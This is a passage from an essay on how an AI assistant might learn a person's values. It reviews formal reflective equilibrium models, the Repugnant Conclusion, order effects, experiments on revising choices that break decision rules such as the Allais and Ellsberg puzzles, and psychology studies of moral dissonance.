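For decades philosophers argued about the method without saying exactly how to carry it out. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned it into something a computer can run. Their model starts with a list of *N* sentences and their negations, and a record of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences they accept. A theory is a consistent set of principles drawn from the same list. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways:

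- **Account** measures how well the theory fits the commitments. The penalty is 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication that the person hasn't accepted. If the penalties add up to *D*, account is 1 − (*D*/*N*)².
- **Systematicity** rewards theories that draw many conclusions from few principles. If *p* principles imply *c* sentences, counting the principles themselves, systematicity is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)². A theory with a single principle always scores 1.
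- **Faithfulness** measures how much of the starting point survives. If the person has dropped or reversed *E* of their initial commitments, faithfulness is 1 − (*E*/*N*)². New commitments cost nothing.

The total score is a weighted sum of the three, with weights that add up to 1. The program finds the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always stops.

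Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example. A person starts with three judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five. The person also starts with the principle that people must let five die if saving them requires killing one. This principle implies the judgements about the judge and the push, but contradicts the judgement about diverting the trolley.

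Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. With these weights, the person adopts the principle and reverses the judgement about diverting the trolley, for a score of 0.994. Keeping all three judgements as separate principles scores only 0.913. The three judgements were already consistent, so the person gives one up only to get a simpler theory.

Changing the weights can reverse the result. If systematicity has a weight of 0.05 and faithfulness 0.40, keeping all three judgements scores 0.988 and adopting the principle scores 0.975. If these are the only two options, the trolley judgement is kept only when faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity.

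The same formulas, with Freivogel's original weights, also apply to the pond and the suit. If the list contains only the woman's three claims, the process stops after reversing one of them, and all three choices score 0.95. The program breaks the tie at random. (Keeping one claim and having no view about the other two would score slightly more, but the process never gets there.)

We can add the principle that nobody may put a luxury before a child's life, and that nothing else about the case matters. It implies the pond claim and the likeness claim, so we drop the suit claim. We can also add a rival principle, that people must rescue those in front of them but may otherwise spend their money as they like. It implies the pond claim and the suit claim, so it ties with the first principle.

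| Sentences on the list | Claim the woman loses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Her three claims | Any one of them, at random | 0.950 |
| The claims and the principle against luxuries | The suit claim | 0.994 |
| The claims and both principles | The suit claim or the likeness claim, at random | 0.996 |

Her confidence in the claims makes no difference, because the model gives every commitment the same weight. Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add individual weights. But even if the penalties matched her confidence, she would still lose the suit claim when the principle against luxuries is the only one on the list, although she is surer of that claim than of the likeness claim. The outcome depends heavily on which principles somebody put on the list.

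### What the simulations found

Beisbart and colleagues tested the model on a network of seven sentences. With 500 random sets of initial commitments, 95% of the end points had the best possible score. When they varied the weights at random instead, the figure was 88%. In one of their examples, a person starts with five consistent commitments that two incompatible principles explain equally well, and the model chooses between the principles at random. Either way, the person drops one of the original commitments and reverses another.

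Freivogel ran 26,000 simulations on random networks and looked for full equilibria, which have the best possible score and a theory that implies all of the commitments and nothing else. Of the 13,621 set-ups that reached at least one, 10,440 (77%) reached only one. But different starting points often led to different equilibria. Of the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to a single full equilibrium, only 648 (27%) reached the same one.

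The process did bring people closer together. Among the pairs that Freivogel compared, the share with compatible commitments rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. In a separate set of 30 networks, a median of 870 starting points led to 22 end points. But for every sentence in every network, some equilibria included it and others included its negation.

Freivogel thinks the demand for systematic theories explains much of this agreement, and reports that compatible results became rarer when that demand had a low weight. This gives some support to Armstrong's worry about processes that lead from many sets of values to only a few end points. The process here narrows people's views partly because it favours simple theories, whether or not those people value simplicity.

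The 77% figure probably makes the method look better than it is. Freivogel chose the weights after searching for ones that often produce full equilibria, and seven sentences are very few. A detailed application of the method to a real principle involved more than a hundred elements, and Freivogel expects longer lists to produce many more ties. A later report, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the model over a wide range of weights and starting points. All four did well at making commitments consistent, but full equilibria were fairly rare, and the results depended so much on the set-up that the report draws no general conclusion about which version is best. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter 2023) used a different model and found that it was surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a few equilibria,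 even when every member was sure to reach one.

Anyone who built a value learner on this model would have to set its weights. A high weight on faithfulness protects particular judgements, while a high weight on systematicity lets a neat principle override them. Beisbart and colleagues say the method itself might require certain weights, the weights might depend on the topic, or each person might choose their own. They admit that if people choose their own weights, the method gives little specific advice and may seem arbitrary.

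For an assistant that serves one person, the last option still seems the most natural, and the woman's desire for coherence is some evidence, though not very precise, about her weights. She may want to be free of contradictions without caring whether one principle explains everything she believes, in which case she has no reason to reverse a judgement like the one about the trolley. Even if the assistant knew her weights exactly, it would sometimes face a tie.

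### The Repugnant Conclusion

The woman can at least find a claim she is less sure of. Population ethics contains a conflict in which every claim seems strong. Carlsmith sets out the argument with three principles, which in plain words are these:

1. **Benign Addition.** If a change improves the life of everyone who exists and also adds new people whose lives are worth living, it makes the world better.
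2. **Non-anti-egalitarianism.** If two worlds have the same population, and one has a higher total welfare, a higher average and a more equal distribution, that world is better.
3. **Transitivity.** If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

In the three worlds with the lizards, A+ is better than A by Benign Addition, and Z is better than A+ by Non-anti-egalitarianism, so Z is better than A by Transitivity. The same steps work however good the lives in A are, as long as there are enough lizards, so the three principles together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Most people who hear this conclusion are confident that it is false.

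There are four possible repairs, and each has a drawback. Giving up Benign Addition means that a change can be good for everyone alive, create only lives worth living, and still not be an improvement. Scott Alexander leans towards this repair. Giving up Non-anti-egalitarianism means that a world with a lower total, a lower average and less equality can be preferred, or at least not ranked lower. Carlsmith points out that people who care about any of these three things have a reason to accept the principle. Giving up Transitivity means that for someone choosing among all three worlds, every option is worse than another. The last repair is to accept that the lizards' world is better.

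The conflict also arises within a single life if, as Carlsmith suggests, we treat the populations as periods in that life. The argument then implies that turning into an extremely long-lived lizard is better than living a wonderful human life, so denying that new lives have value isn't enough to avoid the conflict.

Dropping the weakest claim doesn't help much here. A person might be 0.9 sure of each principle and 0.9 sure that Z isn't better than A. Those confidence levels add up to 3.6, but coherent ones could add up to at most 3, because at most three of the four claims can be true. None of the four is the weakest. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved impossibility theorems which show that the problem goes beyond this argument. Each theorem shows that no ranking of populations can meet every condition on a short list, though each condition seems very hard to deny. A learner that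 insisted on a complete and consistent ranking would have to break at least one condition on each list, and people's desire for coherence wouldn't determine which.

### The order of the questions

According to Freivogel, the philosophers Daniel Bonevac and Tristram McPherson object that the result of reflection also depends on the order in which people consider things. In the formal model, order matters only when the program breaks a tie, because at each step it compares every possible theory or every possible set of commitments. People can consider only a few cases at a time, so order could easily matter more for them.

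Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers judged a set of moral cases affected both their verdicts and the general principles they endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that principles will correct unstable judgements about cases, since the instability had spread to the principles. In a further study they published in 2015, neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effects of order and framing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

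Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that people who know about order effects can try to correct for them. But people can't tell which order gives the right answer just from knowing that order matters. A forum comment, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, also suggests that some people may never settle on a view, because they change their minds again each time they revisit old arguments.

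Judgements can also be coherent even when they depend on an arbitrary starting point. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec called this "coherent arbitrariness" in a 2003 paper. They showed students goods such as wine, chocolates and computer accessories, and asked whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then the students stated the most they would pay. Those with above-median numbers offered between 57% and 107% more than the others. But the students' prices were still sensible relative to each other, and nearly all of them offered more for the better of two wines. Checking only whether a student's prices were consistent would not have revealed that an irrelevant number had influenced them.

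Later experiments cast doubt on the size of this effect. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects of a random price on what people would pay for ordinary goods, and none for lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) used a large sample and failed to shift people's valuations of a bottle of wine. The experiments also concern prices, and a firm moral judgement may be harder to move than a guess about what a keyboard is worth.

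The findings on philosophers apply more directly to the woman and her assistant. Her answer may depend on whether the assistant starts with the pond or with her right to spend her own wages, and either way she will end up with consistent views that she endorses. The assistant can't test this by having the conversation once in each order, because she will remember the first one. It could present both arguments before asking her to decide, then return to the question a few weeks later with the arguments in the opposite order. If her answer changes, the assistant shouldn't treat either answer as her settled view.

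## Experiments on choices that break an accepted rule

Someone who accepts a rule and finds they have broken it can change their choice, give up the rule, or live with the conflict. Economists and psychologists have tested how people respond, mostly using gambles for money, because it is easy to show exactly how a choice between gambles breaks a rule. The best-known case is still Leonard Savage's answer to a puzzle that Maurice Allais gave him over lunch.

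### Savage and Ellsberg

In May 1952 the statistician Leonard Savage was in Paris to present the axioms of his theory of rational choice. The economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two hypothetical choices. In the first, he could have $500,000 for certain (Gamble 1), or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing (Gamble 2). In the second, he could have an 11% chance of $500,000 (Gamble 3) or a 10% chance of $2.5 million (Gamble 4). Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, as many people do.

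These choices broke one of his own axioms, a close relative of independence that people usually call the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some event, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, quote the account that Savage published two years later. He pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets:

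| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100 because they pay the same whichever gamble he picks from a pair. On the other eleven tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. He found that he preferred the sure $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answers.

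As Dietrich and colleagues stress, Savage couldn't tell from the axiom which of his answers was the error. He decided which to change based on his taste for safe money, and a bolder person could have kept Gamble 4 and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. He also trusted the table of tickets more than Allais's description of the same gambles. The table makes the shared tickets easy to ignore, but it also hides the guarantee of winning that made Gamble 1 special.

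Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* describes a second puzzle. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People first choose between a bet that pays $100 if a red ball is drawn and one that pays $100 if a black ball is drawn. They then choose between a $100 bet on red or yellow and a $100 bet on black or yellow. Very often they prefer red in the first choice and black or yellow in the second, because they know the chances of winning those bets. The two choices differ only in what a yellow ball pays, so these answers also break the sure-thing principle.

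When Ellsberg asked colleagues to reconsider, some kept their violations "cheerfully, even with gusto", and others sadly. Howard Raiffa felt guilty and went back for more analysis. Savage also persisted when Ellsberg last tested him, and Ellsberg admits he had been reluctant to test him again. So, on reflection, Savage followed the axiom in one puzzle and broke it in another. These are anecdotes, but the people involved understood the axioms as well as anyone, so confusion is unlikely to explain their choices.

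In an early test in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon talked with people about their choices that broke a rule and let them change those choices. In the most famous early test, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) showed people arguments for and against their choices, and few people changed them. The study had only 29 subjects, and their choices were hypothetical.

### Letting a rule choose

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, wanted to know which rules people accept before anyone tells them that they have broken one. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and offered them six rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Two were transitivity and independence. In plain words, the others were:

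- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Someone who picks a lottery from a set of three also picks it when one of the other two is no longer on offer.
- **Stochastic dominance.** If one lottery gives a better chance than another of winning more than any given amount, choose it.
- **Branch independence.** If two lotteries share a part, replacing that part with something else in both doesn't change which one to choose.
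- **Consistency.** Someone who chooses one lottery over another always makes the same choice between them.

For each rule, participants decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves. They saw the rule drawn with coloured circles that stood for lotteries they hadn't seen. If the decision about transitivity was selected for payment, someone who had accepted the rule and preferred A to B and B to C would automatically get A instead of C. A person who thought a rule was right only some of the time therefore had a reason to refuse it.

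Between 82% and 90% of participants accepted each rule. To check whether people would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of every rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, gives C to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about one participant in ten accepted a typical opposite rule.

Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked many of these choices because they tend to produce violations. Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had refused it broke it 24% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

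In the last stage, participants saw each rule they had accepted and broken beside the choices that broke it. The screen told them that the rule would have chosen differently, and they could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The 468 violations ended like this, with small remainders for people who made other changes:

| Rule | Changed the choice to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Changed the choice to fit the *opposite* rule |
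|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% | 14% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% | 0% |
| Consistency | 79% | 0% | 13% | 43% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 0% | 41% | 25% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% | 24% |
| Stochastic dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% | 44% |
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% | 20% |

The last column covers people who accepted an opposite rule and broke it. Some of its figures are based on very few cases, with only seven for consistency and eight for branch independence.

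Nielsen and Rehbeck treat a changed choice as evidence that the original was a mistake by the person's own standards. On that reading, people made many mistakes when choosing lotteries and far fewer when choosing rules. But they left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved, even though the rule and the choice were on the same screen.

Some of the people who left conflicts standing were probably tired. Participants faced six of these screens on average, and one faced 22. They left 31% of conflicts standing at the first opportunity for a given rule and 40% at the last, a difference that could be chance. In a second version of the experiment, where people had to pay $1 to refuse a rule and so saw more of these screens, the figure rose from 33% to 65%, which is very unlikely to be chance. Others may have wanted to keep both the rule and their choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck cite a view of the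 economist Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues that someone can prefer a rule in general and a different choice in a particular case without having to abandon either. The experiment can't distinguish these people from the tired ones, because both groups left the conflict as it was.

### Which violations people regret

The opposite rules are a useful check on the final stage as well as the first. If people change a choice because they see that it was wrong, they should do so much more often when it broke a sensible rule than when it broke the opposite rule. They did for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. The difference was small for independence, and for stochastic dominance people changed their choices more often when they had broken the opposite rule, though that result is based on only 16 such violations.

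A larger follow-up makes the result for independence look even weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 500 people online and tested only that rule and its opposite. When people had broken independence, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, and the rate was the same for its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online participants paid less attention. That is plausible, but then many of the changes towards independence may also have come from people who weren't thinking hard. Participants who did badly on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence (36% against 17%), while those who did well were about equally likely to do either.

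Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original experiment and ran a preregistered replication with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the standard rules. But they found evidence that people treat violations as mistakes only for irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, and none for the other four rules. Their replication focused on irrelevant alternatives, so the result for that rule is the firmest. The negative results presumably depend on the original data, which are thin for some rules. For instance, people in the original experiment changed 79% of their violations of consistency, but there was almost nothing to compare this with.

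Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, a person who keeps a choice that breaks one of these rules may not have understood how the rule applies to it, and hasn't necessarily decided that the rule has exceptions.

### Seventy per cent on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and got nearly the opposite result. They tested 349 people in Bonn on four rules: transitivity, stochastic dominance, branch independence and a different rule that they also call consistency. This last rule requires people to treat two lotteries alike if both give the same chances of the same prizes.

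The researchers chose lotteries where someone might want to break the rule to avoid regret. In one pair, both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance, so the first is better by stochastic dominance. A single random number determines both payouts, and for a fifth of the numbers the first lottery pays nothing while the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to learn that the other lottery would have paid €30 might choose the second.

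Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ends up accepting the rule and making choices that fit it. They call it intentional if the person ends up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Their main results cover 237 people and four rules, which makes 948 person-rule pairs. In 59% of these pairs the person never broke the rule, and another 25% showed a clear mistake or a clear intentional violation. About 70% of the clear cases were intentional.

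The remaining 16% of combinations fit neither definition, and they include every case in which someone finally accepted a rule and still broke it. Such cases made up more than a third of the violations in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, so the 70% figure leaves out people who may want both the rule and the exception. More than half of the 237 people showed at least one unclear pattern, or broke one rule by mistake and another on purpose.

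A good part of the gap between the two experiments comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a chance to revise only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it. Someone who refused a rule from the start, broke it and was happy with the result never appeared in their figures. Herweg and colleagues included such people. When they left them out, the share of clear violations that were intentional fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule:

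| Rule | Intentional, everyone | Intentional, only people who first accepted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

This doesn't remove the difference. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who settled a conflict over transitivity by changing either the rule or their choices, but not both, dropped the rule about 7% of the time, far below 43%.

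The opposite rules may explain some of the rest. People who have just seen a rule that gives them their least favourite lottery may find ordinary transitivity very attractive. Herweg and colleagues didn't include opposite rules, and people accepted their four rules only 61% of the time on average, with a low of 40% for branch independence. Herweg and colleagues also called each rule a "choice assistant", which sounds less like something a person ought to obey.

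The final stage also differed. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people one violation at a time, whereas Herweg and colleagues showed them all the choices relevant to a rule together, including those that fitted it. This let people see their own repeated choices as a reason to doubt the rule. The possibility of regret also gave people a motive for breaking the rules, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's screens didn't draw attention to that motive.

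Herweg and colleagues tested only one of these changes, the way the screen displayed the lotteries. They showed another 112 people the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, which doesn't reveal when one lottery pays and the other doesn't. Nobody broke stochastic dominance, because the better lottery was now obvious. For the other three rules, between 71% and 87% of clear violations were still intentional. So the display doesn't explain the gap, and it seems regret can't be the whole reason for the violations.

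"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. A person would count as breaking a rule on purpose if they refused it because they like choosing for themselves, broke it without noticing, and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything. Herweg and colleagues answer that 29% of the intentional cases involved a change of mind about the rule, compared with 3% of the mistakes. That shows some thought, but in the other 71% people refused the rule at both the start and the end, which requires no thought.

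### Arguments on both sides

Herweg and colleagues also discuss experiments by Humphrey and Kruse (2024, 2025), who reused Slovic and Tversky's method of giving people arguments about their own choices. In the first, 147 students faced a version of Allais's puzzle for real money. Before they all chose again, the 60 who had broken the sure-thing principle read an argument for following it, and the 87 who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it.

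After reading the case for the principle, 32 of the 60 people who had broken it switched to following it. After reading the case against, 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to breaking it. The number of violations went from 60 to 61.

The total number of violations hardly changed, but they became less random. At first, people broke the principle in both possible directions about equally often. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were in the direction that Allais defended. Nobody has a good argument for the other direction, and half of the people who switched to following the principle had first broken it in that direction. Many people seem to give up a violation when they can't find a reason for it and keep one when they can. This could also help explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck found so many changes, since their participants saw a rule and no argument against it.

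In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) found the strongest movement towards consistency. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and 237 of them came back two to four weeks later. When a student answered the same question differently in two formats, the researchers showed both answers on one screen and asked, without stating any general rule, whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. Students who thought their answers should differ could say so and keep them.

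Among those who came back, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%, and cycles fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Students may have taken the question as a hint that their answers ought to match. To check how readily students changed answers when prompted, Benjamin and colleagues also let them revise pairs that already fitted the rules. Students changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for pairs that didn't fit. So they weren't changing answers at random, but they may have been trying to please the researchers.

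Inconsistencies didn't decline for one rule, which requires people to ignore things that could have happened but didn't. Regret is a feeling about such things. Savage's first answers had a similar appeal, because someone who takes Gamble 2 and wins nothing has given up a guaranteed $500,000. In these cases people have a reason to treat two situations differently, and the rule requires them to disregard it.

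### What an assistant could infer

All of these experiments used choices between gambles, and when the money was real the stakes were small. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants earned about $14 each. They had little to lose by changing an answer, and they hadn't held it for long. The woman who wants to buy a suit has lived by her judgement about her own money for years, and a child's life is at stake. She might think harder than a student choosing between lotteries, or she might be more reluctant to change. So her assistant can't use any of the percentages to estimate what she would do.

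The design of the experiments is more directly relevant, because accepting a rule in Nielsen and Rehbeck's first stage is much like telling an assistant to keep your choices consistent. Most people were willing to let a rule make choices they hadn't seen. But when they later saw a particular choice that the rule would have made differently, they changed their choice to fit the rule only about half the time. So the woman's general wish to be consistent doesn't mean she would approve of a given correction.

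The assistant can make better guesses about some kinds of conflict than others. If her choice between two suits flips when the shop adds a third that she doesn't want, decent evidence suggests that people in her position often see the switch as a mistake. The evidence is much weaker if she pays extra for a refundable ticket in a way that breaks independence, and she may just dislike the thought of regretting her choice. The assistant should also treat her own record as better evidence than any average. Even her record is an imperfect guide, because a person can correct one violation of a rule and stand by the next, as Savage's two answers show.

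If the assistant gives her only the argument for consistency, it will probably make her more consistent, but it won't learn whether the opposite argument would have convinced her just as well. Besides giving her both arguments, it could occasionally point out a conflict with a principle she has no reason to hold, to see whether she gives way to that too. It should also raise one conflict at a time, because her silence means less after the tenth question than after the first.

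If she looks at the rule and the exception and keeps both, the assistant learns that she accepts both, which neither a corrected record nor a list of separate choices would show. It can then follow her exception in that case and the rule elsewhere. If a new case is as similar to the exception as it is to the cases the rule covers, the assistant has to ask her again.

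## How people resolve moral dissonance

The people who broke rules about lotteries had little reason to defend either the rule or the choice, but moral conflicts often involve something people would hate to give up, such as a favourite food or their opinion of themselves as decent. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people find it unpleasant to notice a conflict between two of their own thoughts, and that they try to get rid of this feeling, which he called cognitive dissonance. Moral dissonance is the kind people feel when their conduct or judgements conflict with a moral standard they accept.

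The woman who wants a suit might feel it once she notices how buying the suit fits with what she believes about children and distance. She has at least five ways out:

1. She changes her conduct and gives the money away.
2. She changes a verdict, for example by deciding that people may walk past the pond too.
3. She changes the standard and decides that distance matters after all.
4. She changes her mind about the facts and decides that charities waste most of what they receive.
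5. She stops thinking about it.

Any of these could relieve the discomfort. Festinger expected people to change whichever thought is easiest to change, which may not be the one that is wrong.

### Changing conduct, or changing the facts

Jeff Stone, Elliot Aronson and colleagues got people to change their conduct in a 1994 experiment with 72 sexually active students. Some students recorded a speech urging teenagers to use condoms, then thought about the times they hadn't used one. Afterwards, 83% of this group bought condoms, compared with 33% of those who only gave the speech and 50% of those who only thought about their own lapses. Each group had just 18 people, but a 2019 meta-analysis by Daniel Priolo and colleagues found that the method tends to change behaviour.

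Buying the condoms was easy because they were cheap and on sale in the same building. Giving up meat is harder, and psychologists have found that people who eat it often change their view of the animal instead. Steve Loughnan, Brock Bastian and Nick Haslam (2010) gave about a hundred people either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who had eaten the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general, and gave a cow a lower moral status, than those who had eaten the nuts.

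Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues followed this up in 2012 with three studies of how much mind people attribute to animals, such as the capacity to feel pain or fear. In the first, people attributed less mind to animals they considered more suitable to eat, with a correlation of around −0.4. In the second, meat eaters attributed less mind to an animal when they read that it would be slaughtered for food than when they read that it would spend its time grazing. In the third, people wrote about how meat is produced while expecting to taste either meat or fruit. Those expecting meat attributed less mind to the animals, and people who attributed less mind also felt less bad.

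Tyler Jacobs, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated the first two studies with a much larger sample in 2024 and found both results again. They didn't repeat the third, which is the most direct test of the idea that people change their beliefs to escape the discomfort. So there is good evidence that people see an animal as having less mental capacity when they think of it as food, but weaker evidence about why they do.

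In Carlsmith's example of the dog and the pig, the person examines their feelings while eating pork chops. If the meat studies are right, their judgement of what a pig can feel is especially unreliable at that moment.

People can also avoid the conflict by not thinking about the animal. Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle (2016) showed people pictures of a roast pig with or without its head. People felt less empathy for the pig and were more willing to eat it when the head was missing. They hadn't revised any belief about pigs, so a learner that asked them about pigs would get the same answers.

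### Changing the principle

In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015) studied the principle that in life-or-death situations people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Most people strongly agree with it, but most also think that a surgeon shouldn't kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs.

In the first experiment, 195 people judged six short stories online. The last story was the transplant case for some of them and a story with no moral content for the rest. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the principle, and 67 of them rated it again about six hours later.

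Those who had judged the transplant case agreed with the principle less, both straight away (*d* = 0.79) and six hours later (*d* = 0.59), where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In a second experiment, which 373 people started and 117 finished, some participants saw the principle only after the delay. Among these, those who had judged the transplant case still agreed with the principle less, which makes it unlikely that people were just trying to match an answer they had given a minute earlier.

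Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, but recent evidence makes this less of a worry. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, hints about the expected result strongly affected what participants thought the researchers expected. After a hint in one direction, 85% believed the researchers expected most people to say they would quit a job, compared with 32% after the opposite hint. But the hints had no significant effect on participants' own moral judgements.

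The larger problems are that about two thirds of the people who started Horne and colleagues' experiments never came back, and that no other group seems to have published a direct replication. Horne and colleagues did check that the people who dropped out had given similar first ratings to those who returned. They also concede that some participants may have read the principle more weakly because they weren't thinking of killing innocent people. If so, the transplant case may have changed how people understood the principle rather than whether they believed it.

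On either reading, a person's agreement with a general principle is weak evidence of what they would accept after thinking about hard cases. Here the change was probably for the better, since few people would want an AI to act on the principle as worded. But people can abandon good principles in the same way, as Carlsmith's slave owner could have.

### Changing the verdict

Most people, like the person in Freivogel's example at first, judge that a bystander may divert the trolley but may not push the man. FORRT's *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* lists a large replication that found this contrast at about half its original size (*d* = 1.35 against 2.50), which is still very large. Because the contrast is reliable, researchers have used the two trolley cases to see what happens when people have to consider both at once.

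Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, asked 336 people, mostly Berkeley students, to rate from 1 to 6 how permissible it was to divert a trolley or to push someone in front of it. People who saw only one case rated diverting 4.42 on average and pushing 2.39. People who saw both cases before answering rated them 4.20 and 2.63, so the gap shrank from 2.03 to 1.57.

The change came from the participants who had said elsewhere in the questionnaire that acts such as lying or stealing are permissible if they do more good than harm. Those who tended to think such acts are always wrong kept the two verdicts as far apart as before. The difference between the groups was small and only just statistically significant, but it makes sense. The first group's principle implies that only the numbers matter, so seeing the cases together gave them a reason to treat the cases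 alike, which the second group did not have.

In *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017) made the conflict harder to avoid. They asked 300 people what they would do in one of three situations. In the first, flipping a switch diverts a train so that it kills one worker instead of three. In the second, flipping a switch drops a man through a trapdoor into the train's path, which kills him and saves five. In the third, both emergencies happen at once, and there is time to flip only one switch.

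| Choice | Seen alone | Seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the train, saving three | 75.5% | 18.1% |
| Drop the man, saving five | 41% | 45% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% (divert case), 59% (drop case) | 37.2% |

Some of the fall in the share of people who diverted the train was inevitable, because anyone willing to flip either switch would presumably save the five. But the answers to the separate cases imply that at least 34.5% of people would divert the train and refuse to drop the man (75.5% minus 41%). If they had kept to that view when they saw both cases together, they would have diverted the train, but only 18.1% of people did. The separate answers also imply that at most 24.5% would refuse to flip either switch, yet 37.2% did nothing in the combined case. These comparisons are approximate because different people saw the different versions.

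So people who gave up the usual pair of verdicts moved in opposite directions, and more of them seem to have moved towards killing nobody than towards saving the most lives. Not all of those who did nothing were committed to it. In a second experiment, the researchers told people to assume their first choice was no longer available. Of the 62 people who had chosen to do nothing, 37 then dropped the man and 20 diverted the train. Some may have chosen to do nothing at first because it was an easy way to avoid a horrible decision.

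People could have kept the usual verdicts and still been consistent. According to the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers defend, it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not to use someone's death as the means. On this principle, people may divert the train but may not drop the man. Very few people can state the principle, whereas "do no harm" and "save the most lives" are easy to put into words. Barak-Corren and colleagues think this is a large part of why fewer people gave the usual pair of verdicts when they saw the cases together.

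If they are right, people dropped a distinction because they couldn't explain it, which is a poor test of whether it matters. The woman may be in a similar position if her assistant puts the pond and the suit side by side and she can't say what separates the cases. She may give up a distinction she could have defended after reading some philosophy, or she may realise that there isn't one.

The effect also appears with more than one way of asking. In six studies with 719 participants in total, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that people's judgement of which of two acts is more moral can reverse depending on whether they see the acts separately or together, and on what kind of answer the researchers ask for.

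### Keeping the verdict without a reason

Some people keep their moral judgement even when they can't justify it. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy presented about 30 students with stories, including one in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, use contraception, tell nobody and are glad they did it. An interviewer argued against every reason the students gave. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception. Many students ran out of reasons and still said the act was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

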